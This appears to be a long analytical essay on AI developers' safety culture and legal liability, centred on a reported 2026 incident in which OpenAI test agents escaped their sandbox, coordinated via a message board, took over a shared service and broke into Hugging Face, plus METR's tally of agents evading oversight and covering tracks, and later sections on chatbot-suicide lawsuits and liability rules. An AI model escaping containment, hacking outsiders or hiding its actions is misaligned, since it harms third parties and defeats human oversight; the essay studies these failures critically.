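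These procedures concentrate on releases because a company has an obvious moment to stop and check a model before selling it, but may have no such moment in an ordinary internal test. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

A committee also helps only if people bring decisions to it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that before OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the board had found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review models before release.

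The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses companies' safety culture as well as their procedures. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. One measure commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one: leaders explain the company's framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and risk assessors are independent enough to do their work honestly. Other signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on their reports and does not retaliate.

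This list closely resembles the traits that American nuclear plants use, and it is just as hard to check from outside. A company may publish its whistleblowing policy, for example, but only it knows how many people have used the channel and what happened to them afterwards. A developer could easily publish a few survey answers each year, along with the response rate.

Independent ratings depend heavily on published documents too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. Within eight months both had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. A good grade for policies did not guarantee that a test would stay contained. The ranking may still have been right, since a company with worse monitoring could have had similar incidents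 without noticing.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public information for the report. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments and covering their tracks. The largest developers therefore had good reason to expect this kind of behaviour two months before the Hugging Face attack.

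### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave them a set of security problems in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. It turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Some of the problems may have been impossible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task like that and plenty of time to work on it.

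The table follows the timeline in the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, with the contact of 17 July from Forlini's article.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training used a shared software service as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
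| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use made the shared service crash | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, switched it off and began repairs |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
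| 19–20 July | Another alarm went off | Staff traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents and began to contain them |

People received the warnings but did not pass them on effectively. By 27 June the responders knew about the message board. OpenAI admits that when the service crashed a week later, the board's existence and importance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that a different team had noticed the board in May. Before Three Mile Island, a warning from one nuclear plant similarly failed to reach the operators of another, though OpenAI's teams were in the same company.

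The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm about agents probing a network may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The important question was whether the agents had gone beyond the computers they were allowed to attack. Managers can set that limit before a test begins and require the run to stop if any activity goes beyond it. Under such a rule, the staff on call would not have had to weigh an ambiguous alarm against their colleagues' work.

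Staff could intervene when they wanted to. On 5 July they took the compromised service offline the same day, but it had already crashed, and the crash forced a decision that the agents' behaviour had not. They then treated the episode mainly as a security flaw, so they removed a shared password, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the weakness to the software's maker. These repairs were sensible, but they did not stop the agents from looking for other routes, and the agents began using a new one the day after testing resumed.

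OpenAI also believes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had a good reason to turn some of them off, because testing with them on would understate what a model can do. But this left a highly capable model with no restrictions on hacking under less supervision than a public chatbot. OpenAI could have removed the restrictions and kept the monitoring.

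OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Hindsight is a fair excuse for the individuals involved, since the sighting in May may have looked like another oddity in a training run, and perhaps nobody knew about all three signals that appeared in less than six weeks. It is a weaker excuse for the company, which could have required each team to report any escape, however small, to one person.

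### A misunderstanding at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, as the previous section described.

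The models in these tests already had internet access, so they did not need to break out. Hospitals and airlines guard against such misunderstandings by making one named person confirm the critical step. A developer can go further and have the software try to reach an outside website before every test, and cancel the test if the connection succeeds.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, mentions another lapse of this kind in an essay. He writes that Anthropic has admitted to accidentally disabling some of its own safeguards through incorrect settings, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an article about the essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

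### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, including one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk complained that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

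METR took no payment, and the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and mostly the last week. It excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, its plans for repairs, and the earlier escapes during training.

There is independent evidence about the agents' actions, but almost all the evidence about what staff did comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's own report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised OpenAI for reflecting so little on its decision-making and safety culture.

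OpenAI chose both the investigators and the period they could study, unlike in an air accident investigation. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB decided for itself what to examine, and it examined Uber's safety culture. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, but think it inadequate for a company to set the limits of an inquiry into its own accident. Cotra, one of the investigators, has said the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering.

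METR wants developers to log every such incident and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. Many of its questions are about what motivated the models to misbehave and how their training produced that motive. An accident investigator would also ask the people on call on 27 June how many other alarms they had that day, what their managers had told them to look for, and what would have happened to the project if they had stopped the test. Without those answers, a company could fix the model but leave any organisational causes in place.

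In a closer arrangement, METR and Redwood also each placed one researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

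INPO keeps its findings about nuclear plants private too, but it can pressure a company that ignores them. An evaluator invited by an AI company has no such power and needs the company's goodwill to be invited again.

### What the companies changed

The table compares the main responses with practice in older industries.

| Response in 2026 | Similar practice elsewhere | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
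| OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September | A nuclear plant shuts down after an event nobody can explain | The company alone decides when to restart |
| OpenAI shelved the release of a new model | A regulator withholds approval from an aircraft | The decision depended on the company's own judgement |
| OpenAI isolated its tests better and began to monitor agents more closely | Hospitals fit connectors that make a mistake impossible | Monitoring still needs someone, or something, to act on an alarm |
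| OpenAI centralised its response to incidents | The FAA merged its scattered safety management work | A central team can still miss what other teams do not report |
| OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access | INPO sends inspectors into its members' plants | The company can limit what they see and publish |

A pause in training makes the next run safer only if the company uses it to fix what went wrong. OpenAI's first pause was short. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. On 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the attack, OpenAI began to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Fortune, 2026).

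On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, according to Globes. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that it then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. This was an improvement on July, when OpenAI took a week to discover the attack. But the automatic shutdown was supposed to remove the need for a human decision, and OpenAI again had to rely on its staff to stop the model.

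Anthropic was slower to announce a pause, and Jackson and Ford criticised it for that in late August. On 31 August the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. This was probably OpenAI's most expensive decision. A safety culture is supposed to make a company delay a valuable release over a test result like this. Still, politicians and journalists were watching OpenAI closely when it made this choice. Doing the same when nobody is paying attention would be better evidence that its culture has changed.

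OpenAI's published plan covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and incident response, but not staff retraining. Putting engineering first fits the evidence from hospitals, where reminders and courses are weak remedies. But it was people who decided to let the test run on 27 June and who had to act on the alarm in September. A central response team would benefit from rehearsing both situations.

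### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

On 3 October The Atlantic published an essay by Robinson, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He had worked on much of what outsiders could read about safety at OpenAI, and he thought it was not enough.

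Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". A company can tolerate such failures while they are small and reversible. But Robinson cited a warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which a company might not get the chance to learn from.

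Robinson asked for new science, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that more capable models will behave safely when no one is monitoring them. He also asked for expertise from fields that already manage dangerous technology. In the extracts that thezvi published, he writes that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could easily answer this by saying how many such people it employs.

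In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". This is difficult to reconcile with July, when OpenAI's agents spent days inside another company's systems without its knowledge. OpenAI also said that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, which the events of August and September bear out.

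An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called iterative deployment "a massive success", and argued that if the industry has now learned that going further is too dangerous, it learned this by releasing models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, agreed that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise. But he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the release but teaches little. His distinction is useful because an auditor could apply it. For each release, OpenAI could show which flaws it knew about beforehand and why it went ahead.

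The July attack partly supports Robinson's argument. It happened in an internal test, so releasing products early did not directly cause it. But between 5 and 7 July, staff found a problem, patched it and carried on, which is the habit he describes. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, thought Robinson was right that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. He thought practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough.

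The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), quotes more cynical readers who commented online that people who resign from AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they have sold. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't help establish whether the automatic stop failed.

A better reason for caution is that people who resign are not typical of the people who stay. People leaving OpenAI have criticized it for years. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports a complaint by Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks. Similar complaints from people in different jobs, over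 more than two years, are hard to dismiss, but they cannot show what most of the staff think. An anonymous survey of the kind the EU's code describes could show that.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three employees called this a pretext in a public letter and in posts that KJZZ describes in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

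Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. OpenAI accused Wang of looking at an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

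OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026). It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an evaluation group. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which included continuing to work with outside researchers and preserving people's ability to monitor what models do. METR declined to comment.

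The two sides disagree about OpenAI's motive more than about the events. The researchers do not deny that they talked to outsiders or, in Wang's case, had access to the inbox. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and someone who raises safety concerns can also break a rule. But a company that wanted to get rid of a critic could look for a rule the critic had broken. Achiam said that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that everything depends on what kind of information these three supposedly mishandled. OpenAI has not said what kind of information it was.

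Reason's questions for a just culture would help here. Was there a clear rule about what staff could tell METR? Would an equally careful colleague have said the same things? Had other people kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and what happened to those people? An outside reviewer could look at the evidence in confidence and report only whether OpenAI had treated the three as it would treat anyone else.

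The researchers warned that their dismissal had already made colleagues more reluctant to speak. That reluctance could undermine Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, because evaluators learn a great deal from the employees they talk to. Employees who do not know which conversation could get them fired are safest saying as little as possible. A short written rule on what they may share would protect both the company's secrets and the evaluators' work.

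### Can Anthropic keep its culture as it grows?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and many of its first employees came from the AI safety community. Thezvi, who is often critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that the effort shows in conversations with its technical staff. But he has also met people there who assume the company will manage somehow because it is better run than its rivals.

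That confidence would be a worrying sign in a nuclear plant, because the industry's list of safety culture traits includes avoiding complacency. Good values also do little to prevent a misunderstanding like the one behind the breaches of 2026.

Commercial pressure is another concern. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He did not say which actions he meant. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI.

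Anthropic went public in November. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

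Adler was reporting other people's opinion of where Anthropic's work might lead, not of how carefully its staff run tests. The former employees' account is more relevant to the company's culture, though five people cannot represent 5,000. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted developers to compete on safety.

Anthropic's new shareholders could make this harder. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but they may still object when a delayed release lowers the share price. The founders could once share such a loss with a few private investors, but they will now have to defend it in public every quarter.

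## Who pays when a frontier AI system causes harm, and does that deter the largest harms?

When a frontier AI system harms someone, its developer may have to pay, but usually only if the victim can prove that the company was careless or supplied a defective product. This liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms they could afford to pay for. It deters the largest harms much less, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

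In the United States, liability for harm from AI falls mostly under tort law, the rules that judges have developed on compensation for injuries. Its first big test with general-purpose AI is a series of lawsuits about chatbots and suicide.

### The chatbot death suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had allegedly become obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the chatbot's design and lack of warnings go ahead. The company then settled, so the court never decided whether it was liable.

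Lawyers disagree about what that ruling established. Ramakrishnan reads it as holding that a chatbot is a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The answer matters because some forms of product liability let victims win without proving that anyone was careless. Other American courts have split over whether apps and social media platforms are products, and this ruling will not resolve the disagreement because it came early in a case that settled.

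The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint is partly about safety culture. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, they allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and let its chief executive overrule staff who wanted more time.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron, the company argues that Raine misused the chatbot and broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says that Raine told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it. The argument about the terms of service seems weak, since a company can expect some teenagers in distress to ignore them. The argument about causation is harder to answer, because a jury would have to decide what a boy who was already ill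 would have done without the chatbot.

OpenAI changed the product after the family sued. Thubron writes that the company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although it relaxed some related restrictions a month later. Bad publicity might have led to the change without a lawsuit, but the lawsuit produced much of the publicity.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. Coordination keeps the lawyers from repeating the same document disputes in each case, but it does not determine who was at fault.

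Four of the cases use negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. The law here is California's ban on deliberately helping or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A court would have to decide whether a company can break that law through the words its software produces.

In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusion that she was spying on him. Adams was a bystander, not the user, so she could not have protected herself by choosing a safer chatbot. Her estate is suing OpenAI in the coordinated state proceedings, and his is suing in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss the federal suit as a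 duplicate of the state one.

The number of lawsuits is still growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

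### What the companies object to

AI companies have several defences besides misuse and causation. Mondaq, which looks at the cases from the defendants' side, lists two that protected technology companies for decades. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from lawsuits over what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Plaintiffs try to get around both by suing over a chatbot's design, such as its humanlike manner and its memory of earlier conversations, rather than over particular sentences it produced.

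That approach has worked in the early stages of cases against social media companies. But a plaintiff who gets past these defences must still prove an injury that the law recognises. In a case about online gambling, a federal court in New York dismissed claims of addiction because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

Companies also object to new liability laws on broader grounds. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over safety failures that caused serious harm. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill.

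Ramakrishnan, who is not speaking for the industry, makes a better version of this argument. A developer receives only part of the benefit of its model, so if it had to pay for all the harm, however careful it was, it might hold back a model that does more good than harm. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software helps criminals, but it may help the people who repair the software even more.

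This is a serious objection to making developers pay for everything users do with a model. It applies much less to a test that escapes from the developer's own computers, because no customer was benefiting and the developer controlled every precaution.

### Europe's new directive and American fines

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether to do so. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and someone injured by a defective one can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

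Under the directive, courts presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The company can then try to prove otherwise. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data.

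It leaves some large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers an AI agent broke into would have to sue under other laws. In most cases a developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers do not fully understand their own models, so they may rely on this defence often.

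The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who cannot use the new directive still depend on national law.

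California and New York fine developers for breaking safety rules, even if nobody gets hurt. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Each state's attorney general decides whether to sue, and the money does not go to victims.

Fines of this size are unlikely to change a decision about a major release. If a developer expects to earn $50 million by launching a month early, a $1 million fine will not make it wait. The laws may do more by making companies publish their precautions, because if a company ignores them, a victim's lawyer can tell the jury that it broke its own promises.

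### Harm from a model that nobody has bought

American product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and a developer that only uses a model internally does neither. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a product liability claim over it would probably fail even if courts agreed that AI models are products.

Ramakrishnan gives other examples. An employee might steal a model the company guarded badly and use it to kill people. Or a developer might use an unreleased model to sell its other chatbots online, and the model might encourage a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. In neither case has the developer sold or distributed the model that caused the harm.

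Courts could stretch the definition of distribution to cover these cases, but product liability can reach everyone in the chain of distribution, including people who made no money. A hobbyist who built a small app on a free model could then become liable for the model's flaws, along with the company that trained it.

Negligence law has no such limit, because liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care, not on whether it sold anything. But it usually compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and gives much less protection against purely financial losses. If an escaped agent keeps getting into another company's database without damaging it, that company may spend heavily on investigating and keeping the agent out. Ramakrishnan thinks current tort law offers no compensation for this spending, and suggests that courts could create a new duty based on the federal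 law against hacking.

The kind of accident that frontier developers have actually had is therefore one of those that the law covers least well.

### Four proposals for changing the rules

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier to prove. If a model plainly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury, which could infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless, much as it might if a barrel fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

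He offers two tests for a malfunction. One is whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person had done it, such as encouraging suicide. The other is whether it broke a clear expectation of safety. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

This would help victims who cannot find an expert witness without ties to the developers. It would help less with misuse. A model that explains to a hacker how to break into a bank may be working as its developer intended, in which case the victim would have no malfunction to point to.

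Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability. He argues that a company is negligent only if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken, and that for some dangerous AI behaviour there may be no such precaution, because nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent it. A victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If a developer skipped a month of testing, it could be hard to prove that another month would have found the flaw.

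Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining danger is too great. English judges reasoned similarly in 1951 that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it can't be played without creating a substantial risk. He adds that courts often relax the rules on proving causation when a company was clearly careless. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. A developer that did so would be admitting it had released something it could not control.

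This is a good answer for chatbots that encourage suicide. It is less reassuring for new kinds of harm, because judges and juries would have to decide that a release as a whole was unreasonable even though every rival was making similar releases.

Weil also proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a company's decision creates a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. A company with only $5 billion would leave $195 billion unpaid after the catastrophe, an average of $19.5 million each time it takes the risk. A court could recover this average by adding $1.95 billion to the damages for the smaller accident (0.01 × $1.95 billion = $19.5 million).

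The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such odds. The award in this example is also 195 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the harm or more are constitutional.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. The harm would have to reach at least one of these levels:

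- 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to 500 people
- major disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property in a year

Deaths and injuries could come from a single event or add up over 12 months, so a chatbot linked to 100 suicides in a year might qualify. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and exempts businesses, universities and individuals that only use one. It would cancel contracts that pass the developer's liability on to its customers. A company that published its model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release.

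The bill applies to developing and training a model as well as releasing it, so it would close the gap for internal tests. But it would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody. It also does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims of a $200 billion catastrophe might win in court and still collect only a small part of the damages.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that other developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. The proposal is based on the state funds that take over when an insurance company fails, though it also resembles the nuclear industry's retrospective payments. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, calculated with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

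Friedman hopes that companies would then watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards. This is plausible because a developer would have a direct financial interest in a rival's testing. But the measures he suggests for the formula mostly reflect a company's size. A developer that hired twice as many people to monitor its tests would owe the same amount, so the formula would need to include precautions that an inspector could check.

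Companies would also need to see enough of each other's work to judge it, but they guard their methods closely. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate without fear of prosecution. There are also far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, so without a cap on payments, one catastrophe could bankrupt the entire industry.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion catastrophe

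A company that cannot pay all the damages it might owe is judgment-proof. Friedman illustrates the sums involved with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, using the example of a developer with $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of harm. Without precautions, the chance of that harm is 2%. The developer can choose one of three sets of precautions. For each set, the table shows the cost of the precautions plus the average loss that remains, first for society and then for the developer, which can lose no more than its $5 billion.

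| | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precautions | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average harm to society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| **Total cost to society** | **$2.01 billion** | **$1.05 billion** | **$400 million** |
| Company's average loss under strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $5 million |
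| **Company's total cost under strict liability** | **$60 million** | **$75 million** | **$205 million** |

Strict liability would lead the company to choose the basic precautions, although society would be best off with the comprehensive ones. The company would still take some precautions, because with none its average loss would be $100 million (2% of $5 billion). But it would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe when spending another $190 million could cut that chance to 0.1%.

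Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it took the precautions the court requires. Suppose the company knows that courts require the advanced set. Complying costs $50 million, while choosing the basic set costs $60 million because the company would be liable after a catastrophe. The company therefore complies, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability.

Now suppose courts require the comprehensive set. Complying costs $200 million, while the basic set still costs the company $60 million. The company ignores the standard and risks being held liable.

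On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence can give the company a reason to adopt the advanced precautions but not the comprehensive ones. Moving from the basic set to the comprehensive set might let the company escape liability, which is a reason to consider it, but the move costs another $190 million and saves the company at most $50 million in expected damages. No version of the negligence rule can close that gap, because the company has only $5 billion to lose. Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives the company a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both sets, depending on how closely courts take account of the reduced risk, is therefore misleading about the comprehensive set.

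The result is also a problem for Learned Hand's test of negligence. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive set costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a court that applied his test correctly would require the comprehensive set. This company would then choose the basic set, whereas a less demanding standard would lead it to choose a safer one.

In practice, a company cannot be sure what a jury will decide. Suppose it would certainly lose in court with the basic precautions but have only a 30% chance of losing with the advanced ones. The advanced set would cost $57.5 million on average, slightly less than the $60 million for the basic set. If the chance of losing with the advanced set were 50%, its average cost would rise to $62.5 million and the company would choose the basic set. So the benefit of a negligence rule depends on courts rewarding extra care fairly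 reliably.

A richer company has more to lose, so it behaves better under either rule. With the same precautions and risks, the safer choices become worthwhile for the company once it has roughly these assets.

| | To choose the advanced set | To choose the comprehensive set |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Negligence, if courts require that set | $4 billion | $30 billion |

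Negligence does better in both columns, which supports Ramakrishnan's general point. But its advantage is small for the comprehensive set, and a larger catastrophe could ruin even the richest developer.

He also argues that the liability rule affects how companies make decisions. Under negligence, a company's lawyer can tell managers that better testing might save the company in court. Under strict liability, the lawyer can no longer say this once the possible damages exceed the company's assets, and managers may listen more to the people who want to launch. This seems likely, though it assumes managers consult the lawyer before choosing precautions.

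Friedman's shared liability would not change the company's choice in this example, because the company would lose its $5 billion after a catastrophe whether or not its rivals paid the other $195 billion. The improvement would have to come from pressure by those rivals, who would have a strong reason to pay for some of the precautions.

### Why a company facing ruin may take more risks

Liability can make a company less careful once it has caused a disaster. A lawsuit can take years, and during that time the company knows it may lose everything. Ramakrishnan warns that it might then "gamble for resurrection", taking dangerous risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

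Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion in damages for a catastrophe. If it carries on cautiously, its shareholders will end up with nothing. If it rushes out a powerful new model, it has a 10% chance of making $30 billion, which would leave them $15 billion after the damages. The new model might cause another catastrophe, but the shareholders have nothing more to lose, so the rushed release is worth $1.5 billion to them on average, however many people it endangers.

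A negligence standard makes further recklessness somewhat less likely, because the company still has some chance of winning its case and more reckless behavior could turn the jury against it. But this does little to restrain a company that expects to lose anyway.

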